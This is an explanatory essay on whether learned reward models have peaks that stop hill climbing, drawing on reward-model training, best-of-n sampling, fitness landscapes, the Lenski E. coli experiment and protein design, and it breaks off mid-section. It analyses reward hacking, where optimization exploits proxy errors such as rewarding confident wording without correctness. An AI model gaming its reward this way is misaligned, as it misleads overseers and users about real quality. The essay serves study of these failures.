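# Whether Learned Reward Models Have Peaks That Stop Hill Climbing

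## Reward models, hill climbing and the claim about missing peaks

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which outputs people prefer. It takes a prompt and a candidate output, usually a text, and returns a single number, the score. Developers of language models use reward models because no program can check by rule for many of the qualities they want, such as helpfulness or good style, while people can usually tell which of two answers they like better. A reward model can score far more outputs than people could read, so developers can use it to search for outputs that score highly or to train a system to produce them.

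In nature, a lineage that improves by small mutations can get stuck at a form that no single further mutation improves. One claim is that a learned score has no such peaks, so a search that changes an output step by step can raise the score indefinitely, long after the output has stopped getting better.

### From comparisons to a score

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one, and the reward model is trained on these comparisons. The network is usually a language model with an added linear layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how this layer converts the model's internal state at the end of the response into one number, r.

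To connect these numbers with the annotators' choices, developers borrow a statistical model of paired comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge picks item 1 over item 2 at p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^r allows r to take any value, positive or negative. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r₁) then gives

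P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ, also called the sigmoid, turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 6 gives 0.998.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimizing the loss −log σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ is the score of the chosen response and r₂ that of the rejected one. The loss is 2.13 when the network ranks a pair the wrong way round by 2 points, 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 0.002 when it leads by 6. Each pair's effect on the weights is proportional to 1 − σ(r₁ − r₂), so badly ranked pairs dominate the training and pairs with a wide, correct gap have little effect, although their loss never reaches zero. Another textbook,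 *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

The loss depends only on the difference r₁ − r₂, so scores of 3 and 1 imply the same preference probability as scores of 103 and 101. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, a developer could also add one constant to all scores for a question about cooking and another to all scores for a question about law without changing the loss. A score therefore has meaning only relative to other scores for the same prompt. For example, the model predicts that a response with a score of 8 will beat one with a score of 6 about 88 times in 100. Nobody can tell from a score alone whether a response is good or perfect, or how much room for improvement remains.

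The labels are also imperfect. Two reasonable annotators may disagree, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeler may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model that fits such labels well will reproduce these preferences, so researchers call its output a proxy score and distinguish it from true quality. Because true quality is expensive to measure, experimenters often replace it with a gold score from a second scorer they trust. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its choices.

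### Hill climbing on a sentence

Hill climbing is the simplest kind of local search. It starts from some output, tries a small change, keeps the change if the score rises, and repeats. For text, each small change is usually a one-word edit. Mou (2023), in *Search and Learning for Unsupervised Text Generation*, gives the example of paraphrasing the question "What movie do you like most?". If each step replaces one word, a climb from that sentence might go as follows, with scores made up for illustration.

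| Candidate | Score | Keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| What movie do you like most? | 1.0 | (start) |
| What film do you like most? | 0.8 | no |
| Which movie do you like most? | 1.3 | yes |
| Which movie do you like best? | 1.6 | yes |
| Which movie do you think best? | 0.9 | no |

An output's neighbourhood is the set of outputs that the search can reach from it in one step. Suppose that every other one-word replacement in "Which movie do you like best?" also scores below 1.6. The sentence is then a local maximum, or peak, meaning that no neighbour scores higher, and hill climbing stops there. "Which movie do you think is the best?" might score 1.9, but reaching it takes one replacement and two insertions, and the replacement lowers the score. If the search could swap whole phrases, the second sentence would be one step away and the first would no longer be a peak, even though no score had changed.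 Whether an output is a peak therefore depends on the neighbourhood as well as the scorer. The search in Mou's example did pass through the clumsy "Which movie do you think best?" because, unlike hill climbing, it sometimes accepts a step that lowers the score.

In *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction*, Schumann, Mou and colleagues (2020) used hill climbing to shorten news sentences by choosing which words to keep. Each move swapped one kept word for one dropped word. Shortening a 30-word sentence to 8 words, roughly the average case in their headline data, allows about 5.85 million summaries, but each summary has only 8 × 22 = 176 neighbours. The climb can end at a poor local maximum, so they restarted it from many random selections and kept the best result. On short sentences, where they could also score every possible summary, climbing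 with restarts did about as well as the exhaustive search. Their scorer multiplied a language model's estimate of fluency by a measure of similarity to the source sentence, and used no preference data.

Versions of hill climbing differ in how they pick a step. Schumann and colleagues drew candidates at random and took the first improvement, whereas *Prompt-Based Editing for Text Style Transfer* (2023) uses steepest ascent, which scores all the candidates at each step and moves to the best one if it beats the current sentence. Versions also differ in how they handle a plateau, a connected set of outputs with equal scores. A climber that accepts only improvements can't move between these outputs, while one that also accepts ties can.

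### Best-of-n sampling and training a policy

Best-of-n sampling is a more common way to search against a reward model than hill climbing. The language model writes n responses independently, and the system returns the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the model's weights. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes best-of-n sampling as a popular alternative to reinforcement learning, with comparable performance.

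Best-of-n sampling stays close to the original language model because no draw builds on an earlier one. With n = 1,000, no response can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was before selection. A bizarre text that the model would write once in a billion tries comes out at most once in a million, however high its score. Researchers measure how far a probability distribution has shifted with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier work had taken for the exact value. The bound is about 5.9 at n = 1,000 and about 10 at n = 60,000, so taking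 sixty times as many samples raises it by only about 4.

The other common method trains the language model itself, called the policy. Reinforcement learning changes its weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The usual objective is the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, where the developer chooses β to set how strongly divergence is penalized. Each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without the penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while in best-of-n sampling it grows roughly with the logarithm of n.

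Hill climbing resembles policy training in that each step starts where the last one ended, but it edits a single text and changes no weights. Unless the scorer or the proposal rule includes some measure of fluency, a few hundred accepted edits can lead to a string that no model or person would produce. Peaks matter most directly for hill climbing because it stops when it reaches one, meaning a text with no better neighbour. Such a text need not stop policy training, because a policy spreads its probability over many texts.

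### Fitness landscapes

The term "peak" comes from evolutionary biology, where the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed in 1932 picturing evolution as movement over a landscape. Each point is a genotype, neighbouring points differ by a small genetic change such as one mutation, and the height of a point is the genotype's fitness, roughly its rate of reproduction. Selection moves a population uphill. A peak is a genotype whose fitness any single mutation would lower. Valleys of lower fitness separate the peaks, and a population taking only uphill steps cannot cross them. Biologists call a landscape with many peaks and deep valleys rugged. In the version for text, a sentence replaces the genotype, a one-word edit replaces the mutation, and the score replaces fitness.

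### The argument

Set out in steps, the claim about learned scorers runs as follows.

1. Natural fitness has peaks, at which stepwise improvement stops.
2. Under a learned scorer, an output almost always has a higher-scoring neighbour.
3. Many of these uphill steps are proxy-specific: they raise the proxy score without raising true quality.
4. Therefore a stepwise search against a learned scorer keeps gaining score without gaining quality.

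The idea that a text nearly always has a higher-scoring neighbour is appealing partly because texts have so many neighbours. A text of 500 words, with a vocabulary of 50,000, has about 25 million neighbours by one-word replacement alone. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of scoring higher, there would be 25 better neighbours on average, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 70 billion. This calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence. It also doesn't distinguish learned reward models from natural fitness landscapes, since a protein of 300 amino acids has 5,700 single-mutation neighbours, and the same reasoning would imply that protein landscapes have fewer peaks too.

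Learned scorers are supposed to differ from natural fitness because of their training data. Natural fitness has a real value for every genotype, because an organism that carries it reproduces at some rate. A reward model has labels for only a limited set of outputs and has to extrapolate for the rest. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of how systems exploit their reward signals, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that strong optimization pushes a policy into regions that the training data hardly covered, where the score depends mostly on surface features that merely tend to accompany quality. On this argument, a hill climber that leaves the well-covered region keeps finding upward steps because the network was never trained to give those outputs low scores.

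A proxy-specific step can be an ordinary edit. If annotators tended to reward confidence, changing "The answer is probably 12" to "The answer is certainly 12" can raise the score without making the arithmetic any more correct. Adversarial inputs are the extreme case. They are outputs, found by optimization, to which the reward model gives a badly wrong score. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) attributes failures on novel responses to the limited set of examples human annotators can supply.

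The argument needs each of its premises. If learned scorers do have peaks within reach of the search, the climb ends, whatever share of its steps was proxy-specific. If there are no peaks but most uphill steps also improve the output, the search continues and the user benefits. The argument also assumes, without stating it in its four steps, that the search takes proxy-specific steps often enough to crowd out the useful ones. Even if the argument holds, it shows only that the score can rise without quality improving, which is a milder failure than overoptimization, where quality falls as the score rises.

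The answer matters in practice because stepwise searches are getting longer. Anthropic (2026) reports that after six hours, on average, AI agents hill-climbing safety benchmarks beat the best ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Those agents optimized benchmark scores, but a developer could run the same loop against a learned reward model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay on attacks against learned components, puts reinforcement learning on a learned reward model in its highest risk class for exploitation, on a scale it describes as subjective.

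If learned scorers have peaks, a hill climber stops by itself. Extra computing time then does no harm, and the remaining concern is the quality of the output at the peak. If they have no peaks, and proxy-specific steps eventually crowd out the useful ones, searching past some point raises the score without improving the output, and makes the output worse if those steps lower quality on balance. A developer can't detect that point from the proxy score, because it is still rising. The limit must then come from outside the scorer, such as a cap on the number of steps, a check against a gold score, or a penalty for distance from the original model. The β used in policy training is a limit of this kind, and the reward model's scores do not determine its value, so a developer has to choose it by other means.

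## Four meanings of "unbounded ascent direction"

An ascent direction is a change to an output that raises its score. "Unbounded" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. Let f(x) be the proxy score of output x and q(x) its true quality. In the examples, the outputs are the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which could stand for the number of sentences in an answer. Each number's neighbours are the numbers just below and above it, and the search starts at 0.

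| Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | for every number M, some output x has f(x) > M | f(x) = x |
| No peak | f(x) never exceeds some constant C, yet every x has a neighbour y with f(y) > f(x) | f(x) = 1 − e^(−x) |
| Peak out of reach | peaks exist, but after the last affordable step T the output x_T is not one, and f(x_T) > f(g) for every good output g | f(x) = min(x, 2,000,000 − x), good outputs up to x = 50, T = 1,000 |
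| Decoupling | from some step on, f(x_(t+1)) > f(x_t) while q(x_(t+1)) ≤ q(x_t) | f(x) = x, q(x) = min(x, 5) |

A hill climber can get stuck even when the score has no upper bound. Suppose f(x) = x for even numbers and x + 2 for odd ones, which gives the scores 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on. The scores grow without limit, but a climber starting at 0 moves to 1 and stops there because both neighbors score lower. A climber can also keep improving forever on a bounded score. Under f(x) = 1 − e^(−x), every step to the right raises the score, but it never reaches 1. The gain is 0.63 on the first step and only 0.00003 on the step from 10 to 11.

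Whether a search can reach a peak depends on its budget as well as on the scorer. In the table's example, the only peak is at x = 1,000,000. A search of 1,000 steps ends far from that peak with a score of 1,000, twenty times that of the best good output, so for practical purposes the score might as well have no peak.

Of the four meanings, only decoupling involves quality. In the example, quality stops improving at x = 5 while the score keeps rising. If quality fell after x = 5, the example would show overoptimization.

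### Decoupling does not depend on the other three

If a reward model measured quality perfectly, so that f = q, every step up in score would be a real improvement, whether the score had no ceiling, no peak, or a peak beyond the budget. An imperfect scorer with no ceiling doesn't necessarily mislead the search either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyses policies trained with the usual KL penalty on a reward that contains some error. If the error is light-tailed (roughly, very large errors are exponentially rare), loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward with no more utility than the original model had. The reward can grow without limit in both cases, and the difference is how often the scorer makes very large errors.

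Decoupling can happen even with a bounded score, a handful of outputs and a peak one step away. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. Their example is a robot that may clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen, so it has eight possible plans. Each clean room has a true value of 1, but the proxy counts only the attic. Going from "bedroom and kitchen" to "attic only" raises the proxy score from 0 to 1 and lowers the true value from 2 to 1. No plan has a proxy score above 1, so the search has reached a peak after one step.

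The same robot shows that the choice of step matters. If a step may only add or drop one room, the only step that raises the proxy score is adding the attic, and that always raises the true value by 1. A hill climber limited to such steps never lowers the true value, although the pair of rewards is just as hackable as before. Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking.

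They also found a difference between searching over single outputs and training a policy. For any finite set of policies and any true reward, some proxy exists that ranks the policies differently, by turning a preference into a tie or a tie into a preference, and is neither constant nor hackable. Once the set includes all randomized policies, every non-constant proxy either ranks the policies exactly as the true reward does or is hackable. This is because a policy's average reward depends on the size of the gaps between outputs as well as their order. Suppose three answers have true values of 0, 1 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 2 and 3. The order is the same, so a hill climber that moves to an answer with a higher proxy score also moves to one with a higher true value. But a policy that chooses between the worst and best answers by coin toss averages 1.5 on both measures, while the middle answer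 has a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 2. Switching from the coin toss to the middle answer raises the proxy score and lowers the true value.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the standard of unhackability too restrictive and instead counts reward hacking only when the true reward ends up below a set threshold. This definition and decoupling can disagree about the same climb. If the true reward rises from 2 to 6 and then falls to 4 while the proxy score keeps rising, the last stretch is decoupled, but with a threshold of 3 no hacking has occurred. The threshold suits a developer deciding whether to ship the result, but decoupling is more useful for judging whether more search helps, because that depends more on the direction of change.

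### Text of limited length always has a highest score

A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (words and word fragments) allows about 5 × 10^510 different strings of up to 100 tokens. Any limit on length makes the number of strings finite, so if a reward model returns a definite number for each string, at least one string has the highest score. That string is a peak, however neighbours are defined, because no neighbour can score higher. For such models, "no ceiling" and "no peak" are therefore both false for text of limited length, and can be true only if the text may keep growing. When length is limited, a hill climber that accepts only improvements must also stop eventually, because it never returns to a string it has left.

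For very short outputs, one can find the highest score by scoring every possible output. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. Any one-token answer is a single swap from every other, so barring ties there is exactly one peak. Scoring all two-token answers would take about 16 billion evaluations even with the smaller vocabulary. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used a search that swaps tokens but never adds or removes them, so the length stays fixed and the set of strings is finite.

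Because there are finitely many texts of a fixed length, hill climbing on them must eventually reach a peak. But the limit of 10^510 steps is too large to matter in practice, so the peak may be out of reach.

### A score that grows with length: penalized logP

Chemists who design molecules by computer have a well-documented case of a score that grows with length. The partition coefficient P measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol, than in water. *JANUS* (2021), which presents a search method for molecules, gives the score as

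J(m) = log P(m) − SAscore(m) − RingPenalty(m),

where SAscore estimates how hard molecule m is to synthesize and the last term penalizes rings of more than six atoms. The log P in this formula is itself a prediction. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) points out that it comes from an empirical model with parameters estimated from data, which makes it a simple relative of a reward model.

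*Sample Efficiency Matters* (2022), a benchmark of molecule-search methods, leaves out estimated log P on the grounds that adding carbon atoms to a molecule steadily raises it. A method's result then depends heavily on which molecules the rules allow and how many steps the search may take. If one step can add one carbon, no molecule is a peak and the score has no ceiling. In *Will More Expressive Graph Neural Networks do Better on Generative Tasks?* (2023), the top-scoring molecules are just long carbon chains. Other elements can also raise the score. *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) reports unrealistic molecules with long chains of sulfur, and the 2018 graph network learned, in rare cases, that iodine makes the largest contribution per atom.

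Because of this, published records depend on the length limit. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) lists a best score of 11.8 for a method with a limit and 45.0 for one without. These are different algorithms, so the limit may not explain the whole gap, but JANUS also reports significantly higher scores without its limit of 81 characters per molecule. *TRACE* (2026) limits every method to molecules with at most 60 heavy atoms (atoms other than hydrogen) and treats the score as a diagnostic. With that limit and 1,000 scored molecules per run, its two leading methods reached average best scores of 18.2 and 14.8.

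A cap of this kind removes both "no ceiling" and "no peak". It doesn't remove decoupling, because a chain of 60 carbons can still outscore a chain of 30 under the cap, even though it is no better a drug. Whether a neural reward model's output can grow with length in the same way depends on its architecture, which a later section examines.

### Peaks depend on the neighbourhood

Even with the length fixed, which strings are peaks depends on what counts as one step, as in the paraphrasing example. Four strings are enough to show it. Suppose a prompt asks for a large American city, the answer has two tokens, and a reward model gives these made-up scores:

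| | York | Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 2 | −1 |
| **Los** | −2 | 3 |

If each step swaps one token, "New York" has the neighbours "Los York" and "New Angeles". Both score lower, so "New York" is a peak, and hill climbing that starts there never reaches "Los Angeles", which scores higher. "New York" is no longer a peak if a step can swap two tokens, because "Los Angeles" is then a neighbour.

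Enlarging the neighbourhood can remove peaks but never create them, because a string that scores higher than every neighbour in a larger set also scores higher than every neighbour in any subset of it. If every string is a neighbour of every other, the only peak is the highest-scoring string. But a larger neighbourhood has more strings to check. A 100-token string has 12.8 million neighbours by one-token swaps and about 81 trillion more by two-token swaps.

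In the pattern in the table, each of two changes does harm alone but helps once the other is in place. Biologists call this reciprocal sign epistasis. *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima* (Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that a landscape with K peaks must contain at least K − 1 such patterns, and adds that the patterns alone do not determine how many peaks there are. These patterns are common in language, because idioms, names and grammatical agreement all make the value of one word depend on another.

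### Counting peaks

A string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size a has (a − 1)L one-swap neighbours, because each of the L positions can take any of a − 1 other tokens. For L = 100 and a = 128,000 that makes 12,799,900. Now suppose each string's score were an independent random draw. Pahujani and Krug (2025), in *Complexity and accessibility of random landscapes*, derive the chance of a peak by symmetry. The string and its neighbours are equally likely to have the highest score in the group, so the chance is 1 / ((a − 1)L + 1), here about 1 in 12.8 million. Multiplying by the number of strings gives the expected number of peaks,

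a^L / ((a − 1)L + 1) ≈ 4 × 10^503.

So peaks are very rare, but there are still an enormous number of them. Pahujani and Krug use this result to settle an old dispute in evolutionary biology. Ronald Fisher argued that a genotype with many neighbours is hardly ever better than all of them, while Sewall Wright argued that landscapes are full of peaks. For random scores, both were right.

We can't infer much about how long a climb lasts from how rare peaks are, because a climb heads towards them. Suppose the climber accepts the first improvement it finds. If scores are random, each accepted swap moves it to a random string among those that score higher, which shrinks the share of strings better than its current one by a factor of about 2.7 on (geometric) average. After about 16 such swaps, that share is down to one in 12.8 million, so the climber can expect only one better neighbour, and it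 soon has none. Even if nearly every string has a better neighbour, then, a climb would typically end after fewer than twenty accepted swaps. The earlier estimate for a 500-word text doesn't account for this, because it fixed each neighbour's chance of scoring higher at one in a million, and that chance falls with every accepted swap.

Real scorers are not random in this way. Pahujani and Krug call it "bizarre" to suppose that a single mutation replaces an organism's fitness with an unrelated number, and *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes* (2017) reports that the random model overestimates the ruggedness of measured landscapes. In a reward model, two neighbouring strings share 99 of their 100 tokens, and similar tokens tend to get similar scores. In Christian and colleagues' list for one two-billion-parameter reward model, two versions of "love" that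 differ only in a leading space scored 4.34 and 4.31, and "Love" scored 4.28, while the worst tokens scored near −9.6.

Correlation between neighbours lowers the number of peaks. In the extreme case, each position adds its own amount to the score, whatever the other tokens are. The only peak is then the string with the best token in every position, and steepest ascent reaches it in at most 100 swaps, fixing one position at a time.

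Ghafari and colleagues worked out the cases in between. They measure correlation by γ, which compares the effect of a change in one string with its effect in a string that differs at one other position. With γ = 1 the changes do not interact, and with γ = 0 their formula reduces to the random case. For 100 tokens and a vocabulary of 128,000, evaluating the formula numerically gives roughly 10^440 peaks at γ = 0.9 and 10^220 at γ = 0.99. Strong correlation therefore removes nearly all the peaks but still leaves an enormous number. The formula assumes normally distributed scores and interactions spread evenly over all positions. If only a few positions interact and the rest contribute independently, the number of peaks is far smaller, even with the same average amount of interaction. Ghafari and colleagues checked their predictions on biological landscapes with three to five sites, far fewer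 than the 100 positions used here. The figures for text therefore indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

A reward model with fewer peaks is not necessarily better for the user. Hill climbing on a rugged reward model stops early, at a mediocre score. On a smooth one, it can reach the highest possible score, where any errors in the model are most likely to have been exploited.

### What each step of the argument needs

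The argument's first claim, that natural fitness has peaks, doesn't depend on any of the four meanings. It means only that there are genotypes that no single mutation can make fitter. Genomes of limited length also form a finite set, so the existence of peaks can't distinguish natural fitness from learned scores.

The next step is the claim that an output under a learned scorer almost always has a higher-scoring neighbour. This requires "no peak" if texts can grow without limit, and "peak out of reach" if they cannot. "No ceiling" is not enough, as the zigzag score showed. Rare peaks are not enough either, as the random landscape showed, because the claim has to hold for the strings that a climb actually visits.

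The claim that many uphill steps are proxy-specific is a claim about decoupling at single steps. It doesn't depend on whether the score has a ceiling or peaks, and one could test it on a scorer with thousands of peaks. The conclusion that the search keeps gaining score without gaining quality requires both that no peak is within reach and that score and quality are decoupled throughout the later part of the climb, not just at some steps. No part of the argument requires the score to lack a ceiling.

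## Natural fitness compared with models trained to predict it

The argument about learned scorers assumes that natural fitness has peaks. Some peak must exist, but this matters only if evolving populations reach one in the time they have. There are good theoretical reasons to expect that they do, but bacteria in a long-running laboratory experiment were still improving after 60,000 generations.

### Why natural landscapes should have peaks

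Many traits have a best value. Fur can be too thin or too thick for the climate, for example. Ronald Fisher built a model on this idea in 1930, and *A Family of Fitness Landscapes Modeled through Gene Regulatory Networks* describes it as the first mathematical model of evolution on a fitness landscape. In Fisher's geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with one axis for each of n traits. Fitness falls with the distance d from a single optimum, and a mutation moves the point by a distance r in a random direction. The mutation helps only if it brings the point closer to the optimum. When n is large, the chance of this is about

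1 − Φ(r√n / 2d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 traits and mutations of size 0.1, about 31% of mutations help at a distance of 1 from the optimum, but only about 2% help at a distance of 0.25. Within 0.05 of the optimum every mutation of this size overshoots, so the population is at a peak even though it hasn't quite reached the best trait values.

*The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* contrasts Fisher's model, which has one optimum, with landscapes of genotypes, which can have many peaks because genes interact. It adds that selection can trap a population on one of the lower peaks. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* reaches a similar conclusion from mathematical results on certain random landscapes, which have many local maxima and even more saddle points (maxima in some directions but not in others). A population climbing such a landscape will probably end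 at a local maximum that isn't the global one. The proofs cover only specific random models, which real organisms may not resemble.

Local optima can also stop directed evolution, in which chemists improve an enzyme through repeated rounds of mutation and selection. *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning-Assisted Enzyme Engineering* reports that a campaign can get stuck even when fitter sequences are nearby, because testing one mutation at a time misses combinations that help only together.

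An enzyme also can't convert molecules faster than diffusion delivers them, which caps its efficiency at roughly 10^8 to 10^9 per molar per second. This limit doesn't necessarily create a peak. According to *How far can you go?*, a review of the limits of enzyme activity, gains usually shrink as a protein improves, which suggests that peaks are somewhat rounded.

### Sixty thousand generations of *E. coli*

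In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain. Every day, researchers move 1% of each culture into fresh medium containing a little glucose, and the cells go through about 6.6 generations before the next transfer. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the team can later grow them in the same flask as their ancestor and compare growth rates. Relative fitness, w, is the ratio of the two rates.

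Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski published an analysis of the first 50,000 generations in 2013, using measurements at 41 time points. They fitted two curves, each with two parameters:

- a hyperbola, w = 1 + 0.7007t / (t + 4431), which can never exceed 1.7007
- a power law, w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which slows down but has no upper limit

The curves are hard to tell apart at first. The table shows the values that the fitted equations give.

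| Generation | Hyperbola | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| 20,000 | 1.57 | 1.55 |
| 50,000 | 1.64 | 1.70 |
| 60,000 | 1.65 | 1.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

Wiser and colleagues compared the fits with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalizes extra parameters. Both curves have the same number of parameters, so the power law scored better because it fit the data more closely. They also refitted both curves to only the early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, and used them to predict the rest. The power law predicted the later values accurately, while the hyperbola consistently predicted too little improvement.

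*Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015) then tested both curves on new data, from more than 1,100 competitions with samples taken from nine populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations. The opponent this time was a strain from generation 40,000, because smaller fitness differences can be measured more precisely. Average fitness rose by 5.1% between generations 40,000 and 60,000, while the power law had predicted 3.9% and the hyperbola 1.3%. The hyperbola was clearly wrong. The power law's prediction was slightly too low, but the gap was only marginally significant. All nine populations improved over the whole interval, so none seems to have been at a peak.

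One population came close to stalling, as it would at a fitness peak. It had the lowest fitness at all three time points and gained the least, about 2.5%. Less fit populations usually have more room to improve, so Lenski and colleagues infer that this one got stuck in a region with few beneficial mutations.

A better-fitting power law does not show that fitness has no limit. Good and Desai (2014), in *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics*, simulated several explanations for why fitness gains slowed in six of the populations. In one, the genome has a fixed number of beneficial mutations, each usable once, so fitness has a maximum. This model reproduced the fitness curve well when the maximum was far above the fitness reached in 50,000 generations. A model with a completely random fitness landscape also reproduced the curve.

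Mutation counts distinguished the models better. By generation 40,000 the bacteria carried about 60 mutations, fewer than 30 of which could plausibly be neutral. On the random landscape, beneficial mutations should almost stop after the early burst, which contradicts the count. The simple fixed-stock model also failed. Good and Desai found that a steady gain of about 0.2% per 1,000 generations after generation 10,000 fits the later data nearly as well as a slowing curve does, so the last 40,000 generations contain little evidence that fitness is approaching a maximum.

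Fink and Manhart (2026), in *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*, refitted the original measurements and again found that the power law did slightly better, explaining 70.1% of the variation against 68.2% for the hyperbola. Wiser and colleagues had reported much closer fits because they compared the curves with averages across populations, which hides much of the scatter. In shorter experiments, the difference between the models nearly disappears. *Power law fitness landscapes and their ability to predict fitness* included 230 yeast strains evolved for 500 generations at two temperatures in its analysis and rejected none of its candidate models. The power law was the most probable, with a model that levels off very close behind.

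### Peaks that exist but take too long to reach

An extremely long path to a peak would also explain the bacteria's steady improvement. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, used computational complexity theory to show that landscapes with such paths are possible. He studied the NK model, a standard model of rugged landscapes in which a genotype has N loci (positions in the genome) and each locus's contribution to fitness depends on its own state and the states of K others.

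Kaznatcheev's proof translates a known hard problem, weighted 2-SAT, into the NK model. Each clause in weighted 2-SAT is a condition on two yes-or-no variables, such as "A or not B", and has a weight. The task is to find an assignment where changing any single variable would not increase the total weight of the satisfied clauses. Kaznatcheev gave each clause and each variable its own locus and set the fitness effects so that every uphill path in one problem corresponds to exactly one uphill path in the other. Some weighted 2-SAT problems have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so some NK landscapes with K = 2 do too.

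The translation also shows that finding a local peak on these landscapes is PLS-complete, so a fast general method would also solve every other problem in a large class of local-search problems. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on every landscape of this kind, even one that doesn't move uphill one mutation at a time. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) notes that the same hardness holds for general landscapes whose loci interact only in pairs.

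A climb can be long even on a landscape with a single peak. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2019) describes a construction of Kaznatcheev's that uses semismooth landscapes, which have a single peak because they contain no reciprocal sign epistasis. If steepest ascent takes k steps to reach the peak of such a landscape, adding two loci in the right way produces a new semismooth landscape on which it takes 2(k + 1) steps.

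The climb takes 2 steps with two loci, 6 with four, 14 with six, and about 2 × 10^15 with 100. Even in the last case, the start and the peak differ at no more than 100 loci, but a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour takes a far longer route. Good and Desai found that the later *E. coli* populations accumulated about 1.1 mutations per 1,000 generations. At that rate, the climb would take hundreds of trillions of years.

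These are constructed worst cases, and nothing shows that *E. coli* lives on such a landscape. But they do show that knowing a peak exists tells us little about how long the climb will be. On the random landscape discussed earlier, a climb typically ended after fewer than twenty steps, although the number of loci and possible states was much larger. Kaznatcheev's argument also applies to any function that scores strings, including one computed by a neural network. Natural and learned landscapes therefore differ partly in degree, since either kind can have peaks that are close, distant or practically unreachable.

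### What fitness measures and what a scorer predicts

A clearer difference is that a learned scorer only predicts fitness, and its prediction can be wrong, whereas natural selection acts on reproduction itself.

Researchers lose part of this advantage when they turn fitness into a number. Fink and Manhart compare two common definitions, where G is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a strain multiplies during one day's growth. Fitness per cycle is G_evolved − G_ancestor, and fitness per generation is G_evolved / G_ancestor − 1, which is the *E. coli* team's w minus 1.

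Suppose the evolved strain multiplies 148-fold and the ancestor 55-fold, so G is 5 and 4 respectively. Fitness is then 1 per cycle and 0.25 per generation. If the evolved strain later needs more glucose to make each cell, the food runs out sooner, and G might fall to 4 and 3. Fitness per generation then rises to 0.33, even though fitness per cycle, the evolved strain's advantage over a full day, is still 1.

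Fink and Manhart modelled a population whose start-up delay and growth rate stop improving while its yield of cells keeps falling. Its fitness per cycle levels off while its fitness per generation keeps rising, so whether a researcher finds a ceiling depends on the measure. In the real *E. coli* data, both measures favoured the power law, so the long-term trend does not depend on this choice, but they ranked the populations differently at almost every time point.

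An error in a learned scorer can be far larger than a disagreement between two definitions, because the scorer also has to predict the value of sequences that nobody has measured. In protein design, a laboratory can measure how large these errors become by building and testing the sequences that a network scores highly.

### Proteins that a network scored and a laboratory tested

GB1 is a small part of protein G, a bacterial protein that binds to antibodies. In *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape* (2023), Fahlberg, Freschlin and colleagues trained networks on laboratory measurements of binding for nearly all GB1 variants with one or two mutations. The networks learned from an assay rather than from people's preferences, so they aren't strictly reward models, but a search against them works the same way. The network gives the proxy score, and a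 new laboratory test can give the gold score.

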